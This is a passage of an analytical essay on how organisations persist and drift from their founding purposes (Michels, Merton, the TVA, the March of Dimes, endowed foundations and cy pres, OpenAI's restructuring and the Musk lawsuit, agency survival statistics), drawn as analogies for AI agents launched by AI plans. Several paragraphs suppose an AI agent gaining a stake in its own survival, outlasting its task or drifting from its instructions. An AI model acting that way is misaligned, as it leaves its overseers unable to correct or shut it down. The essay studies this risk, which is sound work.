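Only part of Michels's account depends on people having careers. Members can lose control of a delegate simply because nobody else knows how to do the job, and people could come to rely on an AI agent in the same way. But Michels attributes the officials' change of priorities to their salaries and new social position. An AI agent has neither, so this part of his account would carry over only if something else, such as a contract that rewards length of service, gave it a stake in its own survival.

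### What Michels's critics objected to

Max Weber, Michels's mentor and a founder of modern sociology, read an advance copy of the book and sent his objections in December 1910. Michels had claimed that power is always conservative. Weber replied that the Jacobins of the French Revolution and the directors of industrial trusts had used power to revolutionary effect. Leaders can also be more radical than their followers. Drochon argues that Michels missed this because he accepted the Marxist view that workers are naturally revolutionary, and so saw the party's caution as a betrayal. Many ordinary members wanted better living conditions more than a revolution, so the leaders' policy suited them.

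If so, the party moved away from its written programme while staying close to what its members wanted. Whether that counts as drift depends on whether the party is judged against its founding document or against the wishes of the people it currently serves. The same ambiguity would arise with an agent built by an AI plan if the person who gave the original instruction later wanted something else.

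Another objection, from the political sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, is that Michels counted only direct rule by the members as democracy. This made any separation between leaders and followers undemocratic by definition, so no party that elects representatives could be a counterexample.

Michels also had limited first-hand experience. He was active in Marburg, where small artisans and independent craftsmen dominated the party. Many members were printers, who depended on university-educated authors for work and tended to defer to intellectuals such as Michels. Weber pointed out that factory workers in the big cities were more defiant. Even so, Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts that large parties tend to fall under the control of their professional staff. That is a weaker claim than an iron law, and a study of one party can't establish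 how strong the tendency is.

### Officials who follow the rules too well

Goals can also change among an organisation's ordinary staff. The sociologist Robert Merton (1957), in an essay that first appeared in 1940, described how this happens in a bureaucracy:

1. An organisation needs its officials to behave reliably, so it trains them to follow rules and to feel strongly about doing so.
2. To be safe, it instils more devotion than the work strictly requires, much as an engineer builds a bridge to carry more than the expected load.
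3. The officials become attached to the rules themselves and lose sight of what the rules are for.
4. A case comes up that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. The officials apply the rules anyway and defeat their purpose.

Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew over the South Pole with the American explorer Admiral Byrd. Balchen declared in 1927 that he intended to become a US citizen, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica with Byrd. He had travelled on an American ship and lived in an area the United States had a claim to, but the officials would not treat that area as American soil, because doing so would have meant taking a position on an international question.

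The Balchen case looks more like literal pursuit of a rule than drift. The officials applied the residence rule strictly, even though Balchen had been away serving an American expedition. Merton called this goal displacement because he compared what the officials cared about with the organisation's purpose. Someone who knew only the rulebook would have seen no change, so the same conduct can count as both drift from a purpose and literal pursuit of a rule.

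Several of the causes Merton gives apply only to people. Pensions and promotion by seniority reward caution. Colleagues who don't compete with one another unite to protect their shared interests, and if a newly elected chief offends them, they may withhold information or bring him more documents than he can sign or read. Merton thought that pride in the work often mattered more than self-interest, and noted that even pickpockets enjoy mastering a difficult technique.

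Merton also uses the economist Thorstein Veblen's phrase "trained incapacity", which refers to skills that become a handicap when conditions change. Merton illustrates it with chickens that have learned to come for food when they hear a bell, and later come to the same bell to be slaughtered. This kind of failure requires only a learned response and a change in circumstances, not a career to protect, so a trained AI system could fail in the same way. But the chickens' response stays the same throughout, so the example is poor evidence that an agent's goals will change over time.

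Merton's essay offers a theory with illustrations, and Balchen's case shows that the process can happen but not how common it is. Merton also noticed that competition can limit the process, since a private firm's customers can go elsewhere if its staff are unhelpful, while people dealing with a government monopoly usually cannot.

### An agency that gave its opponents a share of power

The United States government created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933, as part of Roosevelt's New Deal, to develop a poor region of the South. The agency produced electricity and aimed to involve local people in its decisions, a policy it called working through the "grass roots". Philip Selznick studied the agency for his doctorate and published *TVA and the Grass Roots* in 1949.

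The agency went against the political culture of its time and faced pressure from well-organised interests. It responded by giving some of them a part in its decisions, which Selznick called *cooptation*. His main example was the farm programme, which the agency ran through the region's agricultural colleges and the farm organisations allied with them. The agency gained their support but came to defend their interests, even against other New Deal bodies. *Dusty Books?* (Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer, 2018) says that bringing outside interests into the leadership undermined the agency's original goals. Selznick thought the agency had changed for the worse.

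He also observed that an organisation can coopt outsiders formally or informally. When it publicly gives them a title or a seat on a committee, it often shares the work and the responsibility but keeps the power. When it does share power, it tends to do so informally, because admitting it would look illegitimate. Anyone who relied on the agency's official documents to check for drift could therefore have missed it.

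*Power Plays*, by the sociologist Richard Colignon, covers the same history but gives more weight to political conflict. It traces the agency from its origins as a First World War munitions plant to its position as the country's largest electric utility, and emphasises struggles within the New Deal and "ruthless domination". If powerful people were fighting over the agency's purpose from the beginning, it is harder to say what the founder's intent was or when the agency departed from it. A single case can fit both accounts, so choosing between them would require comparing the agency with others under similar pressure.

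Cooptation requires an organisation that cannot manage without outside support, and outsiders who want something in return. It doesn't depend on employees worrying about their pensions, so a plan-built agent that needed money, electricity or legal permission might also make concessions to get them. But a concession changes an agent's behaviour without necessarily changing its goals, and the agent could withdraw the concession once it no longer needed the support. In a human organisation, the outsiders join the group that sets the goals. A software agent's goals would drift in this way only if outsiders gained some control over its instructions, code or training.

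### The polio charity that outlived polio

President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in January 1938 to lead the fight against polio. He put his friend and former law partner Basil O'Connor in charge. O'Connor said that he had never wanted to be a do-gooder but had started to enjoy it. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock 2008) describes how he built up 3,100 county chapters, which raised tens of millions of dollars from small donations. The money paid for research and patients' care.

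In 1951 Jonas Salk, whose research the foundation funded, began developing a vaccine. O'Connor saw that the foundation would eventually achieve its purpose, and compared himself to a head of General Motors whose car was about to become obsolete. He hired Melvin Glasser, a former colleague at the Red Cross, to worry about what would come next.

Glasser commissioned research, and in 1954 the polling company Gallup surveyed 2,000 members of the public while Columbia University researchers interviewed another 1,000, along with 234 chapter leaders. The results suggested that the foundation could probably move into other areas of health if it kept features such as its local chapters and middle-class volunteers. O'Connor decided that closing the foundation would be "a criminal disservice to the American people".

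Glasser then drew up 28 criteria for a new cause. One was that it should threaten people of every region and class, because that would suit a charity that relied on small gifts. Glasser had identified the problems of old age as a huge public health concern, but the leaders rejected them, partly because they expected the public to see the work as welfare and the chapters to find it uninteresting. The leaders were choosing a purpose to suit their organisation, the reverse of what founders usually do. They also considered need. Glasser gathered statistics on disease, looked especially at problems that other national agencies were neglecting, and found 16 areas that needed urgent attention, including birth defects.

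Trials showed in April 1955 that Salk's vaccine was safe and effective. In July 1958 O'Connor announced that the charity, now called the National Foundation, would continue its work on polio and add arthritis, birth defects, other viral diseases and disorders of the nervous system. He described it as a "flexible force" in health, with no commitment to any particular disease.

The new mission did not appeal to the public. Many people thought arthritis was an unavoidable part of old age, and they knew little about birth defects because families often kept affected children out of sight. Contributions had peaked at more than $64 million in 1954. They fell for about ten years and did not return to that figure until the 1980s, when a dollar bought far less. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for treating polio patients. Many volunteers left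 as headquarters merged chapters to save money. But the new mission cannot have been the only reason donations fell. They had started to fall three years earlier, as soon as the vaccine succeeded, because many donors thought the job was done.

The foundation recovered as it narrowed its work. In 1964 it handed its arthritis programme to a reorganised Arthritis Foundation, and by then vaccination had brought polio under control. Virginia Apgar, the doctor who devised the standard score for a newborn's health, travelled the country teaching people about birth defects. Donations rose in 1965 for the first time in a decade. In the 1970s the charity took the name of its old fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes.

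Baghdady and Maddock report that the charity's revenues were $35 million in 1958, when it changed its mission, and more than $244 million half a century later. American prices rose roughly sevenfold in that time, so its income was about the same in real terms.

Tolbert and Hiatt use the sociologist David Sills's 1957 study of the foundation as a leading example of how an organisation's goals change. By the time the vaccine arrived, the foundation had full-time staff, long-term contracts for its facilities and much experience in managing volunteers. All of this would have gone to waste if it had closed. Sills wrote before the foundation announced its new programme, so he could not have known how the change would turn out. Tolbert and Hiatt add that, in studies like his, researchers tend to hint that leaders want to keep their organisations going for their own benefit, but rarely argue it openly.

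O'Connor's enjoyment of the work is a human motive, but the value of existing staff, contracts and skills gives people a reason to keep anything useful running. The owners of a plan-built agent might find it cheaper to give the agent a new task than to shut it down and build another. The agent would then persist because people had chosen to keep it, whether or not it wished to survive.

### When taking up a new purpose does harm

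Sociologists call it *goal succession* when an organisation finishes its work and takes up a new goal. The March of Dimes is close to a pure example. Its leaders planned the move from polio to birth defects for years, announced it at a press conference and continued to sponsor improvements to the polio vaccine. The charity persisted and its goal drifted, but birth defects were a serious and neglected problem, and working on them took little away from the fight against polio.

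The polio patients are the main exception. O'Connor had promised that the foundation would keep paying for their medical care, but in 1960 he ended the payments because the chapters had run out of money. The collapse in donations probably explains this better than the new mission, though the foundation had set out to help these people. The money might also have done more good if the foundation had closed and its donors had given to other charities, a comparison missing from the case history.

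Selznick's account of the Tennessee Valley Authority describes something worse than succession. Other people's interests displaced the agency's original work before it was finished, and the arrangement was informal because the agency could not easily defend it in public. The socialist parties' failure to oppose the war was potentially more harmful still, since they set aside a principle when it mattered most. It is hard to know whether their opposition would have changed the course of the war, so the case is better evidence that their goals drifted than of how much harm resulted.

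For several years, the foundation's donors also refused to pay for a purpose they didn't care about, which helped push the foundation towards a clearer mission. An endowed charity is much less exposed to this pressure because it lives off money it already has.

### The printers' union and other exceptions

In 1956 Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman published a study of the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union that seemed to be an exception to the iron law. Two organised factions competed to run it, its top posts changed hands fairly often, and ordinary members took an active interest in its politics.

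According to Tolbert and Hiatt's summary, unusual events early in the union's history had made open disagreement respectable, and several of its arrangements kept it that way. Members elected their leaders directly and could force a vote on an issue. Officials earned little more than working printers, so they had little to lose if voted out. Printers also worked odd hours, which led them to socialise with one another and talk about union business. The trade alone can't be the reason, because the Marburg printers whom Michels knew were deferential. Tolbert and Hiatt point out that nobody can separate the effects of these factors by studying only one union.

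The small difference in pay supports part of Michels's theory, even though the union is an exception to his law. He thought officials entrenched themselves because they depended on their salaries, and this union's leaders, who depended little on theirs, did not entrench themselves. But the study is mainly about who controlled the union. A union can hold fair elections and still change its aims, so its democracy is not evidence that it avoided drift.

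Joyce Rothschild-Whitt studied organisations that avoid the problem by hardly delegating. In the worker-owned collectives she described in 1979, everyone had to agree on important decisions, and members rotated jobs so that nobody became indispensable. Tolbert and Hiatt think few organisations could work this way. Coleman explained in a later book that people who form an organisation have to give up some control to benefit from it, and that if each of them keeps a veto, it can do nothing unless they all agree. Some protest movements of the 1960s and 1970s found that full participation made it hard to act, although Tolbert and Hiatt cite research by Elisabeth Clemens as evidence that participatory groups are not necessarily ineffective.

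Coleman's dilemma applies to agents built by AI plans even if they have no careers or loyalties. Requiring a person to approve every step would make drift easier to catch, but would remove much of the reason for building an agent.

Selection bias affects these studies too. Lipset and his colleagues chose their union because it looked like a rare exception, and the March of Dimes attracted attention because it had done something unusual. Counts of how long organisations last are only a first step towards estimating how often their goals drift.

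In 1966 the sociologists Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued that the pattern Michels described, in which a movement becomes more cautious and more concerned with its own survival, is only one possibility. Movement organisations also split, form coalitions, disappear or become more radical, depending on circumstances such as how much public support they have and how much they demand of their members. On this view, predicting how a plan-built agent's goals might change would require knowing not only that it would last but also whose support it needed and how easily those supporters could withdraw it.

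## Foundations and charters written to bind later managers

An endowed foundation is a charity funded by money its founder set aside. After the founder dies, it has funds, a written purpose and no living principal, so it is the closest human equivalent to launching an agent and leaving. Unlike the March of Dimes, it can carry on long after people stop caring about its work.

Such foundations are good evidence about how organisations persist and drift, and about what happens when founders use written rules to try to prevent drift. They are weak evidence about whether an AI planner would create an agent, because founders often choose a foundation because they have more money than they can spend and expect to die, and a planner would have neither reason.

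Lawyers call a dead founder's continuing control over property the *dead hand*, or *mortmain*. The term first applied to religious communities. Catholic Answers explains that the law treated such a community as if its members could never die, so it could own property for ever.

### Turgot's objections to permanence

In 1757 the *Encyclopédie*, a major reference work of the French Enlightenment, published *Foundation*, an attack on permanent foundations by Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, who later ran France's finances. Turgot defined founding as setting money aside to serve the founder's purpose for ever. He suspected that the real purpose was often vanity, but he thought permanent foundations would go wrong even when their founders had the best motives.

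Turgot's first objection was that founders cannot foresee what their money will do. He described homes for repentant women, which admitted only those who could prove that they had led a debauched life. The rule was meant to stop managers from diverting the money, but it also prevented the homes from helping women before they fell into that life. He made a similar argument about alms, claiming that poverty was worst in Spain and parts of Italy, where free relief was most plentiful, because relief rewarded idleness. He gave no figures, and relief may have been plentiful there because so many people were poor.

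Turgot argued that even if the founder chooses well, enthusiasm does not pass from one generation of staff to the next. A first-time visitor to a hospital ward feels horror and pity, while the people who work there hand out food and medicine mechanically and chat over the groans of the sick. A guaranteed income makes this worse, because the staff receive it however badly they work. Inspectors may be just as idle or take a share of the proceeds, so they need to be inspected too.

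A foundation's money also loses value. A French pound had once meant twelve ounces of silver, but by Turgot's time it was worth less than a seventy-third of that. When a hospital's fixed income shrank in this way, he wrote, its managers cut beds but kept paying for chaplains.

Turgot then thought that even a foundation that avoided all these problems and did exactly what its founder wanted would become useless or harmful, because needs change. Europe was full of leper hospitals although leprosy had almost disappeared. Such foundations survive partly because some people make a living from them. Even without that self-interest, they can last because closing them takes a lot of trouble and it can be a long time before anyone notices that they have stopped being useful.

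The careless hospital staff illustrate drift, and the leper hospitals illustrate literal pursuit. Rules strict enough to keep idle staff to the founder's purpose would also make it harder to abandon that purpose once it had become pointless.

He preferred voluntary subscriptions, in which people give for as long as they see a need. If the managers diverted the money, the donors would stop giving. He cited the town of Bayeux, whose inhabitants had joined together to find work for beggars who could work and to give alms to those who couldn't. But subscriptions protect only work that enough people will pay for every year.

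### Who should have the power to change a foundation

Turgot concluded that governments may give old foundations new purposes or abolish them. *Turgot, the Fondations and the question of social needs* emphasises that he judged foundations by public utility alone. He gave no independent weight to the founder's intent.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued similarly in "Corporation and Church Property" (1833), particularly about the Church of England. According to *Perpetual Foundations* (2020), a critical commentary, Mill was willing to keep endowments as long as the state could always turn them to new uses. *Perpetual Foundations* objects that Mill's opponents were living clergymen who depended on the funds, so the contest was not really between the living and the dead. A power to redirect endowments transfers control from one group of living people to another, such as politicians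 who might want Harvard's endowment for their own purposes.

If nobody can redirect a foundation, it may waste its money for centuries. But a foundation loses its independence if the government can redirect it at will. The French Revolution wiped out the endowments that donors had built up for schools, as *How Five Centuries of Educational Philanthropy Disappeared in the French Revolution* (2017) records.

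Some Victorians looked for a compromise. An 1867 letter in The Spectator, *Charitable and Religious Endowments*, proposed that the state review each gift's purpose after a fixed period, perhaps fifty years. English law already limited how long people could tie up other property, and the writer saw no reason to exempt charities. Mill returned to the subject in an 1869 article, which the reviewer in The Spectator's *Mr Mill on Endowments* found cautious and moderate. The lawyer Sir Arthur Hobhouse was harsher in *The Dead Hand* (1880). In a passage quoted in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?*, he complained that society had "committed a vast power to fortuitous and irresponsible hands".

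Some endowments paid people to express an opinion. A contributor to the *Monthly Repository*, a magazine reproduced in the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition, described an annual lecture against witchcraft at Warboys in Huntingdonshire, which continued after people had stopped believing in witches. The writer asked whether a preacher could honestly take the fee and use the sermon to explain that the founder had been deluded. The preacher would be lecturing on the appointed subject but using the founder's money to oppose the founder's beliefs.

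### What courts will enforce and what they will change

Courts in England and the United States have generally stopped owners from controlling property for ever, except for charitable purposes. These are traditionally relieving poverty, advancing education or religion, and other work that benefits the public. According to an American legal digest quoted by New Advent, whether a gift is charitable depends on how the money is used, not on why the donor gave it, so even a gift from Turgot's vain founder could qualify. Judges have disagreed about which uses count. English courts once struck down bequests for Masses for the dead as superstitious, while courts in Ireland and Canada upheld them.

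If the trustees of a family trust misuse its money, the family can sue. A charity usually benefits the public, or some group too large to name, so enforcing its terms is mainly the job of a public official. In the United States this is the state attorney general, whose office is the last in Turgot's chain of inspectors and has many other duties. A charity's own trustees can also go to court. Donors traditionally could not sue after making a gift unless they had reserved the right to, though many states have relaxed this rule.

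When a charity's purpose fails, a court can apply *cy pres*, a doctrine named after a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". The court usually asks three questions:

1. Has the purpose become impossible, impractical or illegal? Many American states now add "wasteful".
2. Did the donor have a broader charitable aim, or care only about this particular scheme? If the donor cared only about the scheme, the gift fails and the money may go to the donor's heirs.
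3. Which achievable purpose is closest to the original one?

Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, left money to turn public opinion against slavery and to help fugitive slaves. The United States had abolished slavery by the time the highest court in Massachusetts ruled on the bequest in 1867. The court redirected the money towards educating freed people in the South and helping poor black people in and around Boston.

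A foundation can also have more money than its purpose requires. *Perpetual Foundations* mentions Bridge House Estates, founded in 1282 to maintain bridges in London. It still maintains them, and the legal doctrine of cy pres allows it to support other projects that benefit the city.

A separate doctrine, *deviation*, lets a court change how trustees run a charity while leaving its purpose alone. Both doctrines fill gaps in what economists would call an incomplete contract when the person who wrote it is no longer there to renegotiate.

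### The Ford Foundation's broad charter and the Buck Trust's narrow one

Edsel Ford, the son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. Its charter committed it to scientific, educational and charitable purposes for the public welfare, which rules out very little. After Edsel and Henry died in the 1940s, the foundation received most of their company's non-voting shares. This made it very rich, spared the family a huge tax bill and left the family in control of the company.

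Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, resigned from the foundation's board in December 1976 after more than thirty years. In his resignation letter he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that it was hard to find any recognition of this in its work, and even harder in the universities it supported.

Henry Ford II's letter is better evidence of one trustee's disappointment than of a foundation betraying its founders, though people often cite it as proof of betrayal. The charter was so broad that he could hardly have accused the other trustees of breaking it. The foundation's wide-ranging programme also went back to a study the board commissioned in the late 1940s, when he was the foundation's president. And if the family mainly wanted to keep control of the company, the foundation had served that purpose very well.

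Beryl Buck's will was much narrower. She died in 1975 and left oil shares worth roughly $10 million to help the needy and support other charitable work in Marin County, California. Shell bought the oil company in 1979, and by the mid-1980s the Buck Trust held several hundred million dollars for one of the richest counties in the country. In 1984 the San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, asked a court for permission to spend some of it elsewhere in the Bay Area, where many more people were poor. The foundation argued that Buck had not foreseen such a large sum and would have wanted to help more widely. The attorney general opposed the request.

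The court refused the request in 1986, after a trial that lasted months. Charitable work in Marin was neither impossible nor impractical, and the judge held that cy pres does not apply merely because money would do more good elsewhere. The San Francisco Foundation gave up its role, and a new Marin Community Foundation took over.

The ruling protects donors from trustees who believe they have found a better cause. It also left poorer people across the bay without money that would probably have helped them more than it helped anyone in Marin. Pursuing a goal literally typically has this kind of drawback, though here the harm was good left undone rather than damage to anything people already had.

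### Barnes's instructions and Rosenwald's closing date

Albert Barnes made a fortune from an antiseptic and spent much of it on paintings by Renoir, Cézanne, Matisse and others. In 1922 he created a foundation in Merion, just outside Philadelphia, to teach people how to look at art. His trust document left very little for later managers to decide. After his death, the pictures had to stay where he had hung them, and the trustees could not lend or sell them. He also limited public visits and confined the endowment largely to bonds, whose value inflation eroded much as it had eroded the incomes of Turgot's hospitals.

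Barnes died in 1951, and by the end of the 1990s his foundation was running out of money. The investment rules were partly to blame, but the managers had also spent heavily on lawsuits. In 2002 the trustees asked a Pennsylvania court to let them move the collection to the centre of Philadelphia. Three large charities had offered to help raise money for a new building if the collection moved.

Judge Stanley Ott approved the move in 2004. He reasoned that the location was a means to Barnes's educational purpose, so the doctrine of deviation allowed him to change it. The attorney general, whose job was to enforce the terms, supported the move. The new gallery opened in 2012, with rooms that closely reproduce Barnes's arrangement of the pictures.

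Opponents believed that a smaller rescue could have kept the collection in Merion, and that Philadelphia's wealthy institutions, which Barnes had despised, had taken control of the collection. The move did little obvious harm, since the public can now see the paintings much more easily, but the judge overrode an instruction that Barnes had made as plain as he could.

Julius Rosenwald, who ran the retailer Sears, Roebuck, limited how long later managers would run his foundation but did not try to control what they did with it. The Rosenwald Fund, which he set up in 1917, helped to build about 5,000 schools for black children in the rural South. In 1928 he told the trustees to spend everything, including the capital, within 25 years of his death. He argued that organisations that go on indefinitely tend to become bureaucratic and half-hearted, and that later generations could provide for their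 own needs. He set out his views in "The Trend Away from Perpetuities", an article in *The Atlantic* in December 1930.

Rosenwald died in 1932, and the trustees closed the fund in 1948, nine years before its deadline. Southern states still segregated their schools by law, so the problem the fund worked on was far from solved. Edwin Embree was its president from 1928 until it closed, so the deadline was never tested on a generation of managers who had no connection with the founder.

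### OpenAI's founders disagree about what they founded

Judges had to guess what Buck and Barnes would have wanted. OpenAI's founders are alive and disagree about what they intended.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It announced that its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a capped return. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times their investment. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the subsidiary.

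The nonprofit's board tried to use that control in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not run the organisation without the staff who supported him.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a revised version in October. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors and held about 26% of the company. The restructuring removed the profit caps. The attorneys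 general did not oppose the final arrangement but obtained conditions, including a requirement that directors put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests on questions of safety and security.

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He first sued early in 2024 and refiled the case in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). He says the founders had agreed to build a nonprofit for the public benefit. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back and "stealing a charity".

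OpenAI's lawyers replied that no binding agreement required it to remain purely a nonprofit, and that it had to become more commercial because advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of computing, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). Altman and other co-founders also maintained that Musk had known about the plans all along, as PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports. In early 2018 Musk had proposed taking control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by making it part of his car company, Tesla. Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever turned him down, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

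That proposal makes it harder to believe that Musk thought the nonprofit form was essential, but someone could accept a for-profit subsidiary in principle and still object to what this one became. OpenAI's argument about costs explains why OpenAI wanted investors, but it doesn't show whether the original goal survived the investors' terms. As in the Barnes case, the two sides disagree about whether a feature of the original arrangement is part of the purpose or a means that managers may replace.

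The court did not settle the question. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled on the Merits* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury found that any harm to Musk had happened before the cut-off dates for those claims, August 2021 and August 2022 respectively.

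The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). So they did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, and warned that the ruling created a precedent for looting charities. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, since the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. OpenAI's lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk had founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023. By July 2026 xAI had taken a separate trade-secrets case against OpenAI to the Ninth Circuit.

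Time limits on lawsuits are awkward when an organisation moves away from its purpose in small, public steps. A donor who sues early may have little to complain about, while one who waits until the whole change is obvious may be too late. Without a time limit, though, anyone who worked with or invested in the organisation could be sued over decisions made long before.

OpenAI's history shows that an organisation's structure can change greatly within ten years, even while its founders are watching. People still dispute whether its goal drifted, and the trial did not establish that the change was harmful.

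### Which restrictions lasted

Buck's geographical limit and Rosenwald's closing date held. An outsider could easily check whether a grant went to Marin or whether a fund had closed, without judging anybody's motives. It is much harder to establish whether a grant serves the public welfare or whether an AI company benefits humanity. But Barnes's instructions were as easy to check as Buck's and Rosenwald's, and they failed. Following them cost more than his foundation could afford, while Buck's trust had more money than Marin seemed to need. With so few cases, the different results could also be due to who the judges and attorneys general were.

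Outside enforcers made the founders' terms harder to change, but they did not always defend those terms. Attorneys general fought to keep Buck's restriction, supported removing one of Barnes's and negotiated over OpenAI's. Trustees therefore had to justify changes to someone else, which the Ford Foundation's trustees never had to do. OpenAI's self-imposed profit cap lasted only about six years, and the people with the strongest financial reasons to remove it helped negotiate its replacement.

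Every restriction that held made its foundation less adaptable. Buck's money could not be spent outside one county, even if the need was greater elsewhere, and Rosenwald's could not be spent on problems that lasted beyond 1948. The Ford Foundation could take up almost any cause, but its charter gave nobody a way to hold it to the one its founders might have preferred. Strict terms did the clearest damage at the Barnes Foundation, where investment rules meant to protect the endowment helped bring about the move that Barnes had tried to prevent.

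A closing date seems the most useful of these devices for a plan-built agent, because it limits both drift and literal pursuit without requiring anyone to state the goal correctly. It would not stop an agent that caused harm quickly, like the paperclip swarm. The agent must also be unable to change the date. Rosenwald's trustees could have asked a court for more time, but they chose to finish early.

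## How often organisations last, and how fast groups drift in the laboratory

Measuring how often organisations persist requires picking a set of them without knowing how they turned out, then counting the survivors. Well-known cases such as the March of Dimes cannot show this, because they were not picked that way. Researchers have made such counts for American government agencies and for companies. The nearest thing to a measured rate of drift comes from experiments in which psychologists planted a habit in a small group and then replaced its members one by one, but neither these experiments nor the survival counts measure harm.

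### Two counts of American government agencies

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal*, tested the common belief that government agencies hardly ever disappear. He listed the 175 agencies inside the executive departments of the US government in 1923 and found that 148 still existed in 1973. The other 27 (15%) had disappeared, a rate of about one a year for every 300 agencies.

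Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the government's official directory, which has an appendix of abolished bodies, to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997 the government had terminated 251 of them. Lewis gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. His data cover 6,550 years of agency life, so the government terminated about 3.8% of agencies a year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate. If that rate stayed constant, half of all new agencies would be gone in about 18 years.

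Much of the gap comes from how the two men chose their agencies. Kaufman compared two snapshots, so an agency founded in 1930 and abolished in 1945 appears in neither. Even a complete snapshot overrepresents long-lived organisations. Suppose a government founds ten agencies a year, nine of which last five years and one of which lasts a century. After a century, it will have 45 short-lived agencies and 100 long-lived ones on any given day, even though only one in ten new agencies is long-lived.

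Lewis reports Kaufman's result as 27 deaths among 421 agencies, which makes the agencies look even more durable than Kaufman found. The 421 includes 246 agencies that appeared after 1923 and still existed in 1973. Kaufman would not have listed these if they had died, so none of them could have counted as a death.

The agencies also differed in age and type. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of termination is highest about five years after it starts work. Many of the agencies on Kaufman's list had passed that point before he began counting. All the agencies on his list belonged to executive departments, which may have made them safer than independent agencies. Older agencies were also more likely to have been created by an act of Congress, and Lewis found that such agencies were about half as likely to be terminated as those set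 up by executive action.

### What Lewis counts as a death

Lewis doesn't count an agency as dead if it only changes its name or moves whole into a larger body. He does count it if its name, location and functions all change, even if its staff and some of its work carry on. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, but gave its remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. The Bureau of Mines, which Congress closed in the same year, lost its staff and most of its functions. Lewis counts both as deaths, though the Commission's case looks more like a reorganisation.

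Lewis stresses that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once it has the legal authority to carry it out. So although agencies are terminated fairly often, their tasks mostly continue. Someone worried about plan-built agents might care about how long an agent lasts or how long its activity continues. If a company keeps replacing one AI agent with another and gives each the same instructions, the activity continues even though no single agent lasts long.

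The persistence claim is about how often agencies outlast their tasks, and neither count measures that. A patent office that has operated for two centuries has not outlasted its task, because people still want patents. Kaufman's 148 survivors include an unknown number of agencies that survived because they still had work to do.

The counts don't record purpose either, so an agency that kept its name while its goals changed completely could appear as a survivor. Lewis notes that the share of agencies lost would be higher if he had included those whose mission changed so much that they became fundamentally different, but he did not try to count them.

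### Why governments close agencies

Lewis also estimated what raises an agency's risk of termination in a given year. The risk is about 67% higher when the president belongs to a different party from the president in office when the agency was created. It roughly doubles when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. It more than triples when one party controlled both at the agency's creation and the other party now controls both. War makes termination about two and a half times as likely, because presidents reorganise the government to fight.

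These results suggest that agencies end when their opponents gain enough power to close them. Whether an agency has finished its job or wastes money seems to matter less. *Political Learning from Rare Events* even found that governments were less likely to terminate agencies when deficits were high. A plan-built agent might have no organised opponents and nobody with clear authority to switch it off. If the comparison with agencies holds, such an agent could last a long time even without wanting to.

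By Lewis's estimates, agencies designed to be temporary faced three to four times the usual risk of closure. This fits the case of the Rosenwald Fund, whose trustees closed it before its deadline. But governments usually make an agency temporary because its task will end soon, so these agencies may have closed because their tasks ended rather than because their closure was planned.

Glor (2013) searched for studies of how often organisations die and found 33, of which 21 passed two rounds of screening. She expected private companies to have the highest death rates, but the American federal government had the highest average, with the private sector second. The ranking could easily depend on the definition of death, since abolishing an agency and moving its work elsewhere is very different from a shop going bankrupt.

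### Companies that disappear without failing

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a large financial database, and as dead when it stopped. By this measure, about half of listed companies die within a decade or so. Estimates of this half-life range from 10 to 12 years when they include companies still alive in 2009. Leaving those companies out lowers the estimate to 7 years, because it discards the longest lives.

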